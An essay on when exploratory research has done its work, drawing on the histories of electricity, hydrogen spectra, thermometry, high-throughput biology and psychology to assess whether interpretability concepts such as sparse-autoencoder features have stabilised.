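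Niels Bohr supplied the theory in 1913, 28 years after the formula. In his atom, the electron's energy at level n is −13.6/n² electronvolts, so a drop from level 5 to level 2 releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/25) = 2.86 electronvolts as light of 434 nanometres. Bohr could also calculate Balmer's constant from the charge and mass of the electron, Planck's constant and the speed of light. With the values he had, he came within about 6 per cent of the measured figure. Bokulich and Bocchi describe how Birge later used this connection in reverse, requiring the accepted values of these constants to be consistent with the measured lines.

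The theory could also settle questions that the law could not. In 1896 astronomers found lines in a star's light that fitted Balmer's formula if n could take half-integer values such as 3½, so they attributed them to hydrogen. Bohr attributed them to helium that had lost one electron. He predicted that helium's version of the constant would be four times hydrogen's, because its nucleus has twice the charge. The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016. Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, although it moves slightly. Because he knew he had made this simplification, he could correct for it, and the corrected ratio of 4.0016 turned the discrepancy into evidence for the theory.

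### Temperature, from the 1700s to the 1850s

Thermometry fits Kuhn's argument worst, because people measured temperature usefully for well over a century before they could say exactly what they were measuring. Hasok Chang tells this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

A thermometer shows how much a liquid has expanded, and to convert that into degrees we must assume the liquid expands evenly as it gets hotter. To check this, we would need to know the temperature already. Thermometers filled with different liquids also give different readings. If we mark each one 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point, with equal divisions between, then when a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads about 44 and a water one about 26. Even the boiling point was unreliable, because Jean-André De Luc found that water with the air removed could reach 112 degrees without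 boiling.

De Luc tried to choose between thermometer liquids by mixing equal weights of water at 0 and 100 degrees, which he expected to give a true temperature of 50. Mercury's reading came closest, and he recommended it in 1772. But his test assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, and others soon disputed that assumption.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a test that needed much less theory. An object has only one temperature at a time, so two good thermometers of the same type must agree. Mercury thermometers failed because their readings at high temperatures depended on the kind of glass. Thermometers that measured the pressure of air agreed even when Regnault filled them with air of different densities, so he used air. His test could show that other thermometers were wrong, but not that air thermometers were right.

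William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature in a way that did not depend on any substance. In the 1854 version, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at the higher temperature to the heat it gives out at the lower. For boiling and freezing water this ratio is 1.366, and the pressure of air in a closed vessel rises by almost exactly the same factor between those temperatures. Thomson and James Joule could therefore use air thermometers to measure how far air departs from the ideal, and then correct the thermometers.

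Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Researchers start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to learn more, and correct it with what they learn. Thomson needed Regnault's measurements to develop his theory, and Regnault needed a century of imperfect thermometers. Kuhn could answer that the argument about thermometers ended only when a theory arrived, but researchers might never have developed that theory's concept of temperature if they had waited for it before measuring.

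Researchers easily forget the decisions behind a standard once it works. In the passage Steinle quotes, Fleck adds that the system of earlier experiments and decisions eventually becomes self-evident, and researchers stop noticing that they use it.

### High-throughput biology, from 1995

Molecular biologists had stable concepts such as "gene" and "messenger RNA" long before they had instruments that could survey thousands of genes at once. They began to explore more when DNA microarrays arrived in 1995. Laura Franklin, who now publishes as Laura Franklin-Hall, attributes this to efficiency. She calls such instruments "wide" because one run measures very many things. A hypothesis about which gene to measure saves a lot of work when each measurement takes a separate experiment, but little when one run covers all the genes.

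Richard Burian, another philosopher of biology, argued in 2007 that biologists need exploration even where the background theory is strong. His example was microRNAs, short RNA molecules that reduce the output of other genes. In 1993 Victor Ambros's group was studying a gene that controls the timing of development in a small worm, and found that it produces an RNA of about 22 units and no protein. For seven years this looked like a peculiarity of worms. In 2000 researchers found a second such RNA and then detected it in many other animals, including humans. In 2001 several groups searched systematically for short RNAs and found dozens more. Biologists had settled most of the field's concepts by then, but those concepts did not include this class of regulators.

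In human genetics, exploration sometimes replaced theory-driven work. During the 1990s, researchers who studied depression and other common disorders often tested a few genes they had reason to suspect. Many of the results did not hold up in larger samples. From the mid-2000s, geneticists increasingly turned to studies that test about a million points across the genome without selecting genes in advance. These studies are exploratory, but because they make so many comparisons, researchers count a result only if chance alone would produce it less than once in 20 million tries.

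This history is consistent with Kuhn, because decades of qualitative biology came before the mass measurements. It also shows that a mature field can keep exploring. Each survey ends once it has covered its genes, and biologists then test the interesting ones individually, often while another survey is under way. Scheel and colleagues note that high-throughput experiments now cover the effects of millions of genes, antibodies and other compounds.

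### Psychology and early hypothesis tests

In 2001 the psychologist Paul Rozin argued that social psychology had copied the methods of advanced sciences before doing the groundwork. In his view, testing models by experiment suits a field that has already identified its main phenomena and shown where they hold. He also thought that psychologists misunderstood the advanced sciences. He compared articles in psychology and biology journals and found that biologists published much more purely descriptive work, often guided by informed curiosity rather than a particular hypothesis.

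Scheel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after psychology's replication crisis, in which many published findings failed when others repeated the studies. Reformers responded by making hypothesis tests stricter, for example by asking researchers to register their predictions and analyses before collecting data. Scheel and colleagues argue that the stricter tests exposed a deeper problem, which was that many researchers could not say what their theories predicted.

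A psychologist choosing a sample size needs to know how large an effect to expect, and she should get that estimate from her theory. Psychologists often express the size of an effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. For a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect, which *Nature Human Behaviour* requires for studies it accepts in advance, she needs about 105 people in each group if d is 0.5 and about 650 if d is 0.2. But according to Scheel and colleagues, researchers mostly take the 0.5 from convention or use their software's default settings.

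They trace such guesses to missing groundwork on concepts, measures, causal relations and the conditions under which an effect should occur. For example, "priming" in cognitive psychology meant an effect that lasts seconds, but social psychologists borrowed the word for effects that supposedly last months. "Grit" correlates so highly with the older concept of conscientiousness that it may add nothing. Yarkoni makes a related argument in *Induction is not optional (if you’re using inferential statistics)*, that a statistical test bears on a verbal claim only if both refer to roughly the same set of possible observations, and that most tests in psychology fail this condition.

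Scheel and colleagues cite research on *kama muta*, the feeling of being moved or touched, as an example of better practice. The researchers began with interviews, diaries, historical texts and observation of rituals. They then built a questionnaire, checked it in 19 nations, and removed items that did not translate. At first they thought the feeling arises when a close relationship suddenly intensifies. But people also reported it when listening alone to certain music, so the researchers revised the hypothesis: a relationship need only become salient. They have not yet tested the new version properly, because they have no reliable way to make a relationship salient in the laboratory.

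The psychologist Mark Rubin objects to what he calls the "phenomenon-first" approach, whose defenders want psychologists to establish that an effect exists before they test explanations of it. Rubin argues that the two tasks overlap, because researchers must check that no existing theory explains an effect before they can call it new. A tentative explanation can also help them decide where to look. For example, if men report higher self-esteem than women only where they have higher status, a researcher who hasn't considered status might measure the difference in the wrong places and get inconsistent results. Rubin quotes Iris van Rooij and Giosuè Baggio, who doubt that collected effects will add up to knowledge without a prior theoretical framework.

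The history of physics offers examples for both sides. Balmer had no explanation for the spectral lines he studied, and the copal surprised Dufay because it broke a rule he had just found, not because it contradicted a theory of electricity. But Ampère's early idea about currents in magnets helped him decide what to try. Scheel and colleagues count some theoretical work as groundwork, so Rubin's objection also has less force against them than against stricter defenders of phenomenon-first research. One of their examples is the proposal that animal signals are honest because they are costly. Biologists spent about a decade on mathematical models to find out when this could be true, and only then tested it under those conditions.

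Another reply is that psychology has no reason to imitate physics. In *Social Psychology and the Pragmatic Conduct of Science*, Crandall and Schaller argue that discovering laws is not a goal of either scientists or their discipline. That may be a good reason not to wait for a psychological equivalent of Coulomb's law, but it does not answer Scheel and colleagues, because a researcher who only wants to know whether an effect exists still has to define and measure it.

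The table gives approximate dates, because the start of an exploratory phase is partly a matter of choice.

| Case | What stabilised first | What ended the exploration | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric charge | Dufay's rule for attraction and repulsion | Coulomb's law settled how force depends on distance | 52 years (1733–1785) |
| Hydrogen's lines | Balmer's formula, in borrowed concepts | The formula ended the search for a pattern, and Bohr's atom explained it | 28 years from law to theory (1885–1913) |
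| Temperature | Usable but imperfect thermometers | Thomson's definition, with corrected air thermometers | Over a century (early 1700s–1850s) |
| High-throughput biology | Concepts such as "gene", before the surveys began | Nothing, although single surveys end | Over 30 years so far (from 1995) |
| Social psychology | Methods for testing hypotheses | Researchers often skipped it, according to Rozin | Unfinished |

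## What signs show that exploration has done its work?

No single event ended exploration in the histories so far. It is hard to tell when exploration has done its work partly because people ask two questions at once, whether a theory can now guide work and whether exploration should stop. A theory can guide work when researchers can use it to choose their next experiment and to notice when it fails. Faraday's concepts could guide his work long before he stopped exploring.

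The literature on experiment suggests five signs. Four mostly help show whether a theory can guide work: stable concepts, regularities that carry over to new cases, predictive quantitative laws, and experiments that can decide between competing explanations. The fifth, falling returns from exploration, helps show whether to stop exploring.

### Stable concepts

One sign is that concepts have become stable, meaning that different people get the same units, even with different instruments and over repeated runs. This sign comes from Steinle's argument that nobody can state or test a hypothesis without a reliable language. Dufay's two electricities support it, because anyone with a glass tube and a piece of copal could sort electrified bodies into the same two groups. Ampère and Faraday are a case against it, because each had settled concepts but the two sets were incompatible.

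To check this in interpretability, researchers could train two SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds, then find the closest match in the second SAE for each dictionary direction in the first. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine, which for directions of length 1 is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Identical directions score 1, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.8, and two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions almost always score near 0. The researchers would choose a threshold in advance, say 0.9, and report the share of directions in the first SAE whose closest match reaches it. They would then repeat the comparison with other dictionary sizes and other methods.

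*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with identifying a model's features. Depending on the experimenter's choices, a sparse autoencoder can split one dictionary entry into several narrower ones, and researchers have no principled reason to prefer either version. Researchers also use "feature" both for a component inside the network and for the property of the input that it represents. Two groups could therefore agree that a model has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and still have found different components.

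Disagreement between methods does not always discredit a concept, though. Bokulich and Bocchi list a third measurement of the speed of light from Birge's time, made by Mercier in 1924 with electric waves along a wire. His result was 96 kilometres per second below Michelson's, about three times his stated error. Physicists still treated both as measurements of one speed, because Maxwell's theory implied that they were. Interpretability researchers have no such theory, so when two of their methods return different units, they can't tell whether one method has gone wrong or each has found something real.

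Agreement between SAEs can also mislead, because SAEs of the same design are trained with the same penalty and could all learn a direction that lowers the penalty but that the network never uses.

### Regularities that carry over

A regularity carries over when it correctly predicts what researchers will find in a system they have not yet examined. Feest and Devezer report that the statistician John Tukey, who developed exploratory data analysis, warned against mistaking patterns in one set of data for natural laws. The idea of a magnetic pole passed this kind of test, since according to *Conceptual change* it helped scientists understand objects as different as electrified wires and the Earth. In Elliott's example, the toxicologists' rule that harm grows with the mass of the dose held for a long time but then seemed to fail for nanoparticles.

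A group that has found a circuit in one model would write down, before examining a second model, roughly where the circuit should be and how deleting it should change that model's behaviour. The second model should come from another developer and have different training text. Correct predictions about new inputs to the first model would be much weaker evidence.

Even a regularity that holds in models from different developers could fail in a model with a new design, because current language models are built similarly and learn from overlapping text. Vague findings also carry over too easily. For example, "some direction in the model is related to politeness" is probably true of almost any large language model, so confirming it in a tenth model adds little.

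### Predictive quantitative laws

One sign that exploration has done its work is a predictive law. Researchers have one when they can state a number and a margin of error in advance for a case outside the range they used to fit the formula. This sign comes from Kuhn's argument that scientists rarely find a law unless they already have some idea of it. If he is right, a predictive law is also indirect evidence that the field has good concepts, although it may have borrowed them, as Balmer did.

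*Strong Inference* (Platt, 1964), an article about why some sciences advance faster than others, describes one successful prediction. The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman had sorted particles into groups by their properties. One group should have had ten members in four rows, but only nine were known. The masses in the three known rows were about 1,232, 1,385 and 1,533 MeV. Each row was about 150 MeV heavier than the last, so the missing particle should have had a mass of about 1,680 MeV. Experimenters found it in 1964, and its mass is 1,672 MeV. Biot and Savart's law is a case against treating successful prediction as a sign that exploration has done its work, because the law was correct although the theory behind it was not.

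The prediction must fall outside the fitted range. Suppose, for example, that researchers train SAEs with three dictionary sizes, measure the reconstruction error of each, and fit two formulas to the results.

| Dictionary size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error | 100 | 81 | 64 | not yet measured |
| Formula A: falls by 20 per cent with each doubling | 100 | 80 | 64 | 33 |
| Formula B: falls by 18 points with each doubling | 100 | 82 | 64 | 10 |

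The formulas fit the three measurements equally well, but their predictions differ by a factor of three at size 32. If researchers published these predictions before measuring at that size, a correct one would count as a sign that exploration has done its work.

Platt also argues that rough agreement is dangerous. When a calculation and an experiment agree to five decimal places, they rule out many alternatives, but when they agree to only one or two, the formula may be no better than a rule of thumb.

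### Deciding experiments

Rival hypotheses are ready for a deciding experiment when researchers can state them so that one possible result would count against one of them. Platt wanted scientists to routinely list the alternatives, design an experiment whose possible results would each rule out at least one, get a clean result, and repeat the process with whatever is left. He credited this routine for the rapid progress of molecular biology and particle physics, though critics have accused him of idealising those fields.

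One of his examples is the question of whether the two strands of DNA separate when a cell divides. In 1958, Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl grew bacteria on heavy nitrogen and then moved them to ordinary nitrogen for one generation. If the strands stayed together, half of the DNA would be heavy and half light. If they separated and each gained a new partner, all of it would have a density in between, which is what Meselson and Stahl found.

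In another of Platt's examples, one version of Gell-Mann and Ne'eman's scheme implied that there are particles with one-third of the usual electric charge. Experimenters did not find any, and Platt concluded that physicists must reject that version. Physicists now accept these particles, called quarks, and think the searches failed because quarks never occur alone. The searches could rule out quarks only if any quarks that existed could be knocked loose, and nobody had established that.

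Steinle quotes Fleck's remark that experiments become better defined once a field has been "sufficiently worked over", which helps to explain both results. A field that can design deciding experiments has therefore probably done a lot of useful groundwork. But Fleck added that such experiments are no longer independent, because they depend on a system of earlier experiments and decisions. If one of those decisions is wrong, a well-defined experiment can give a clear but wrong answer.

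Suppose one hypothesis is that a single direction makes a model answer in French, and the rival is that several mechanisms can each do so. Removing the direction should stop the model from answering in French if the first hypothesis is right, but not if the second is. Researchers would need to decide beforehand how little French counts as stopping, and check that the removal has not damaged the model in general.

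Deciding beforehand matters because people can explain almost anything afterwards. Platt tells a story, which he says may be apocryphal, about a chemist who explained to his class why one chemical bond is longer than another. When a student pointed out that a table showed the first bond was shorter, the chemist said this was easy to understand too.

### Falling returns

One sign is falling returns, meaning that the same amount of exploration yields fewer new phenomena or concepts than before. This sign has the least support in the literature. Platt comes closest to describing it when he complains about "studies that can be continued indefinitely" and warns that measuring one spectrum after another can become a substitute for thinking, but he gives no way to tell when that has happened.

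One sign is that new observations rarely turn out to be of a new kind. I. J. Good published a way to estimate how often they will in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Suppose researchers pick 200 SAE features at random and sort them by what they respond to. If 60 kinds have appeared only once, the chance that the next feature will be of a new kind is about 30 per cent. If 40 kinds have appeared only once after 2,000 features, the chance is about 2 per cent. The estimate is valid only if the researchers also record the dull and baffling features.

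A lack of surprises can suggest that exploration has done its work. After Balmer found his formula for hydrogen's visible lines, further lines in the series appeared where it predicted, with few surprises. But the sign can mislead, as it did with microRNAs, where biologists knew of only one for seven years and then found dozens.

Hydrogen also shows how diminishing returns can mislead. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley examined hydrogen's red line with a more precise instrument and found that it is two lines very close together, which Balmer's formula does not predict. Returns fall for a particular instrument and way of sorting the results. If SAEs stopped turning up new kinds of feature, that would be weak evidence about what a different method would find.

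### Which signs are necessary, and is any sufficient?

A theory can guide work only if its concepts are stable enough that any remaining disagreement about them is too small to change the result of a test. Otherwise, two groups that run the same test can't tell whether their results conflict. Concepts outside the theory can stay unsettled, and even those in it don't need final definitions. Ampère completed his formula while he was still revising its terms, and thermometers were useful long before anyone had a good definition of temperature.

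Some possible result must also count against the theory. An experiment that could decide between the theory and its rivals is usual but not necessary. According to *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation*, the theories that grew out of Ampère's and Faraday's work were too different to compare directly, yet both guided research for decades.

Regularities that carry over between systems are necessary if a theory is supposed to cover more than one. Interpretability researchers usually want such a theory because developers keep replacing their models. Predictive laws are not necessary, as Faraday's career shows. Platt thinks that many of the great issues in science, perhaps most, are qualitative, and Meselson and Stahl settled theirs without a formula.

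None of these signs is sufficient, because a concept can be stable and still be wrong for the purpose. *The epistemic goal of a concept* (Brigandt, 2010) distinguishes what a concept refers to, the inferences it is used in, and the goal scientists pursue by using it. The reference can be settled while the concept serves the goal badly. For example, any balance will give the same mass for a dose of particles, but a toxicologist who records only mass will miss differences in surface area. One milligram of round particles 20 nanometres across has fifty times the surface area of one milligram of the same material in particles 1,000 nanometres across.

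Williams and colleagues similarly argue that the right way to divide a network depends on what researchers want to know, just as biologists choose whether to study organs, cells or molecules. A division that helps researchers control a network's outputs may not help them detect deception. Even if every SAE run returned the same entries, those entries could be the wrong units for detecting deception.

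A law can hold while people still disagree about what it describes. Platt notes that Bohr's theory and Erwin Schrödinger's later one predict the same value for the Rydberg constant, which determines the constant in Balmer's formula. In Bohr's atom the electron circles the nucleus at fixed distances, while in Schrödinger's it is a wave spread around the nucleus. Balmer's formula holds under both theories because it relates only wavelengths and whole numbers, which physicists could measure and count without knowing what an electron does. Similarly, a formula linking dictionary size to reconstruction error could be accurate while researchers still disagree about whether dictionary entries are features.

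Decisive experiments come closest to being sufficient evidence that exploration has done its work, because they require usable concepts and hypotheses that can fail. If a field regularly produces such experiments and they replicate, its theories can guide work on those questions. The quark searches show that such a field can still get a particular answer wrong.

### A ready theory does not mean that exploration should stop

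A theory that can guide work may even create more to explore. Bokulich and Bocchi mention the discovery of Neptune. Newton's theory did not match the observed orbit of Uranus, so astronomers calculated where an unknown planet would have to be and found it in 1846. Mercury's orbit didn't match the theory either, so they looked for another planet, but there wasn't one. Einstein explained the mismatch in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

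The two questions can have any combination of answers:

| Can a theory guide work? | Does exploration still bring new things? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Faraday after 1821, biology since microarrays |
| Yes | Few | Hydrogen's visible lines soon after Bohr's theory |
| No | Yes | Electricity when Dufay began |
| No | Few | Hydrogen's visible lines just before Bohr's theory |

When exploration turns up little that is new and no theory is ready to test, researchers have more reason to change their instruments or concepts than to start testing hypotheses. When exploration still turns up new things and a theory is ready to test, the choice depends on the resources each kind of work needs and who can do it. The situation can also differ between topics in the same field. Researchers might have a testable theory of how a model keeps track of open brackets but no idea how it decides to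 refuse a request.

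## Have the basic concepts of interpretability settled?

The first of the five signs is stable concepts, and the main concept to check in interpretability is the feature. Researchers disagree about what "feature" means, and they often get different features when they apply the same method twice to the same network.

### What counts as a feature?

Sharkey and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that the field had no satisfying formal definition of a feature, although its most popular methods are meant to find features. Some researchers now call a dictionary entry a "latent", because "feature" has come to mean several things.

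Whether the feature "starts with S" is present for a word such as "short" depends on the definition of "feature". Barez and colleagues describe how an SAE can have an entry that seems to respond to words beginning with S but stays off for "short". A narrower entry for "short" comes on instead, while a linear probe for the first letter still responds strongly.

| What "feature" means | Is "starts with S" present in the activation for "short"? |
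|---|---|
| A property of the input | Yes, because the word begins with S |
| A direction from which a linear probe can read the property | Yes, because the probe responds |
| An entry in a learned dictionary | No, because the entry is off |
| A structure in activation space that predicts a concept and affects how the model expresses it | Unknown until someone changes the structure and checks how the model spells |

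Barez and colleagues adopt the last definition. It requires more evidence than the others, but two groups could meet it with different structures for the same concept. For example, researchers have found a single direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues warn that other structures may also affect refusal. Their survey also isn't fully consistent, because it ties features to concepts that people can interpret but defines concepts to include ones that people have no words for.

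### Are features directions?

The linear representation hypothesis would settle part of this dispute, because it says that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Its two core claims, according to Sharkey and colleagues, are that the directions add up when several concepts are present, and that the size of each contribution shows how strongly its concept is present. The two-neuron example with A and C at strength 2 follows both rules, since 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (0.8, −1.6). A strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts, and a weak version covers only some.

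There is good evidence for the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks represent some features linearly. Linear probes detect many properties, and SAEs find directions that people can interpret. Steering is the strongest evidence, because a single vector can change a model's behaviour in the intended way. But these methods look only for linear structure, so their successes don't show how much of the network they miss.

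The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent every concept as a direction, is false for some networks. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of symbols and found that the networks stored the symbol at each position by the size of the activation rather than its direction. The same year, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models place the months of the year around a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction can represent the month.

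An earlier version of the linear representation hypothesis required every feature to have one dimension. Sharkey and colleagues report that later work refuted this requirement and clarified the hypothesis. The clarified version allows multidimensional features, such as the months of the year, but it rules out less. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. That is a reason to look for directions first, but researchers can't use it to predict whether the next concept they study will be a direction.

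The months also show why this matters for SAEs, which can only use single directions. Suppose activations lie evenly around a circle. Four dictionary directions at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees can rebuild every point, because each point is a weighted sum of the two directions nearest to it. Four directions at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees work equally well. The reconstruction error and the penalty are the same for both sets, so training doesn't favour either.

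### What changes when only the procedure changes?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and text, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. With about 131,000 features per SAE, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, SAEs with different seeds shared only 30 per cent of their features. They found the same problem in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several SAE designs.

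The SAEs described earlier, with a ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the entries, were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries for each input. Barez and colleagues write that often fewer than half of the features stay the same across seeds.

SAEs would fail Regnault's test for thermometers, because two SAEs of the same type disagree. But the entries that don't match between seeds could be either noise or different ways of dividing up something real, as with the circle. In that example, the closest match for any direction has a cosine of only 0.71, so a threshold of 0.9 gives an overlap of zero even though both dictionaries cover the same plane.

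*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) finds evidence for both explanations. For each SAE feature, it estimates the probability that a similar one reappears in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones each had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. In a synthetic test with known features, SAEs from different seeds recovered the same low-dimensional spaces but divided them into different dictionary entries. This makes seed dependence less damaging than the 30 per cent figure suggests, but a rare feature could still matter for safety if it concerns a rare, dangerous behaviour.

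The training text also affects the dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on ordinary text generally lacked good entries for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats had them.

A larger dictionary also changes the units, because one entry in a small SAE can split into several in a larger one. Barez and colleagues give the example of an entry for "bank" that splits into "investment bank" and "river bank", which is an improvement. In a worse case, the new entries respond to the word "bank" in any context. Researchers disagree about whether splitting is a problem, but it has no natural stopping point. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a dictionary could eventually have one entry for every data point.

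In feature absorption, a general entry fails to come on because a more specific entry has taken over part of its direction, as happened with "short". Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, s for "starts with S" and t for the word itself. An SAE could reconstruct it exactly with two entries of strength 1, using a total strength of 2, or with one entry that points halfway between s and t, with strength 1.41. The merged entry is sparser and has a smaller penalty, so training favours it. The "starts with S" entry then stays off for "short" but works for other words, which makes it an unreliable detector. David Chanin and colleagues, who named the effect, tested for it in hundreds of SAEs and concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity was not enough to remove it.

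### Can an SAE reconstruct well with the wrong units?

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so it is hard to tell whether an SAE has found them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (February 2026) avoided this problem by making synthetic activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by summing about 20 of them with varying strengths. They trained four SAE designs on these activations, each with 3,200 dictionary entries and about 20 active per input, to match how the data was made.

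They counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation.

In the simpler version of the test, every feature was equally common. Three designs reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, which limits the number of active entries across a batch of inputs, found 3 of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, so the data contained enough information to recover nearly all of them.

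In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and TopK recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, which partly explains the high scores. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9 per cent of features produce about 59 per cent of all the activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance and still miss about 90 per cent of the features.

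Differences in frequency can't explain the result in the simpler version, where all features were equally common. The SAEs in that version learned a dictionary that differed from the true one but could still rebuild the activations fairly well. With 32 times as many directions as dimensions, many different sets of 20 directions add up to nearly the same point. Explained variance measures only how close the sum is to the activation, not whether the directions are the right ones.

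Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real models, where they could not check the answer. They compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE stayed at or near its random starting values, using two layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and one layer of Llama 3 8B. A "frozen decoder" SAE fixes the dictionary directions. A "soft-frozen decoder" SAE lets them move but keeps their cosine with their starting values at 0.8 or higher. A "frozen encoder" SAE fixes the weights that determine which inputs turn on an entry, but training can still adjust thresholds and dictionary directions.

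They judged the SAEs on explained variance, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. To test interpretability, a language model described 200 entries and then used the descriptions to guess which passages activate them. Sparse probing checks how well the best single entry for a concept, such as positive sentiment, classifies texts. Causal editing replaces the entries for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", after which the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The table gives results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 active entries per input.

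| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. They compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure. Across several layers, designs and baselines, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

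The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction it learns. That leaves a lot of room for learning, since two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried requiring a cosine of at least 0.95 to the starting value, which allows a learned part of at most 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but sparse probing only fell to 0.64 and causal editing to 0.68.

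The frozen decoder is a cleaner test because its directions are never trained. It scores 0.69 on sparse probing, where guessing scores 0.5 and the trained SAE scores 0.72, so most of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing doesn't depend on learned directions. With tens of thousands of entries to choose from, some will fit almost any given concept. These scores can therefore no longer count as evidence that an SAE has found the units a network uses. The study does not show that trained SAEs find nothing real, and Korznikov and colleagues say that they are criticising the evaluation methods rather than SAEs in general.

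The study may also explain some of the seed dependence. In one SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5 per cent of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most dictionary directions were still close to their random starting values. If directions move little after that, different starting values will lead to different dictionaries.

### Can better training recover the right units?

Better training methods may not fix this. The three designs that failed in the synthetic tests were already recent improvements, including Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries in larger ones so that general entries survive. TopK did much better, and it also led on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features. But on real activations its frozen versions again came close to the trained one, and Paulo and Belrose found it less stable across seeds than the older ReLU design. A method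 that does well on synthetic data may therefore not be the best one for a real model.

Mathematicians have studied when the units can be recovered uniquely. The usual model is that each activation is a sparse combination of true directions plus noise. The units are identifiable if training can recover these directions, apart from their order and scale. This depends on the dictionary's coherence, μ, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its directions. In 2003 David Donoho and Michael Elad proved that if a code has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active entries, every other code for the same activation has more. In the two-neuron example, μ is 0.8 and the limit is 1.125, so the guarantee holds only when a single feature is active.

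More directions in the same space raise the lowest possible coherence. The table uses this minimum for each setting, so the real limits are lower than those shown.

| Setting | Dimensions | Directions | Lowest possible μ | Active entries the guarantee covers | Active entries used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic test | 100 | 3,200 | 0.098 | up to 5 | about 20 |
| SAEs on Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 73,728 | 0.021 | up to 24 | 80 to 320 |

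Neither setting comes close to meeting the condition, even though the theorem assumes a known, correct dictionary and no noise. Recovery may still be possible, since TopK recovered nearly every feature in the simpler synthetic test, which was well outside the guarantee. But researchers can't rely on the theorem to show that their SAE has found the right units.

Others change the network so that the condition is easier to meet. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a language model together with its SAE while pushing the dictionary directions towards right angles with one another, which makes the features easier to recover uniquely. The resulting dictionary describes the fine-tuned network, and it describes the original only if fine-tuning preserved the original's mechanisms. Similar task performance doesn't establish that, because two networks can produce the same output in different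 ways.

### Does there have to be one right set of units?

Features that recur across models would be evidence that researchers are finding something real. Barez and colleagues distinguish two claims about how similar models are. Weak universality is the claim that separately trained models arrive at similar algorithms, and recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support it. Strong universality adds that the models' internal representations converge. The evidence for this stronger claim comes mostly from similarity scores, which recent studies found to be fragile.

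But recurrence could also come from similar training text. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Thomas Heap and colleagues in which SAEs found interpretable features in transformers with random weights. Such features must come from the text or the architecture, because those networks were never trained. Researchers who find the same feature in two models should therefore check whether it also appears in an untrained one.

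Williams and colleagues question whether there must be a single correct set of units. They compare networks to organisms, which biologists study at several levels. On their view, splitting only looks like a defect if we assume that one level of detail is correct. Paulo and Belrose interpret their own result similarly, calling an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

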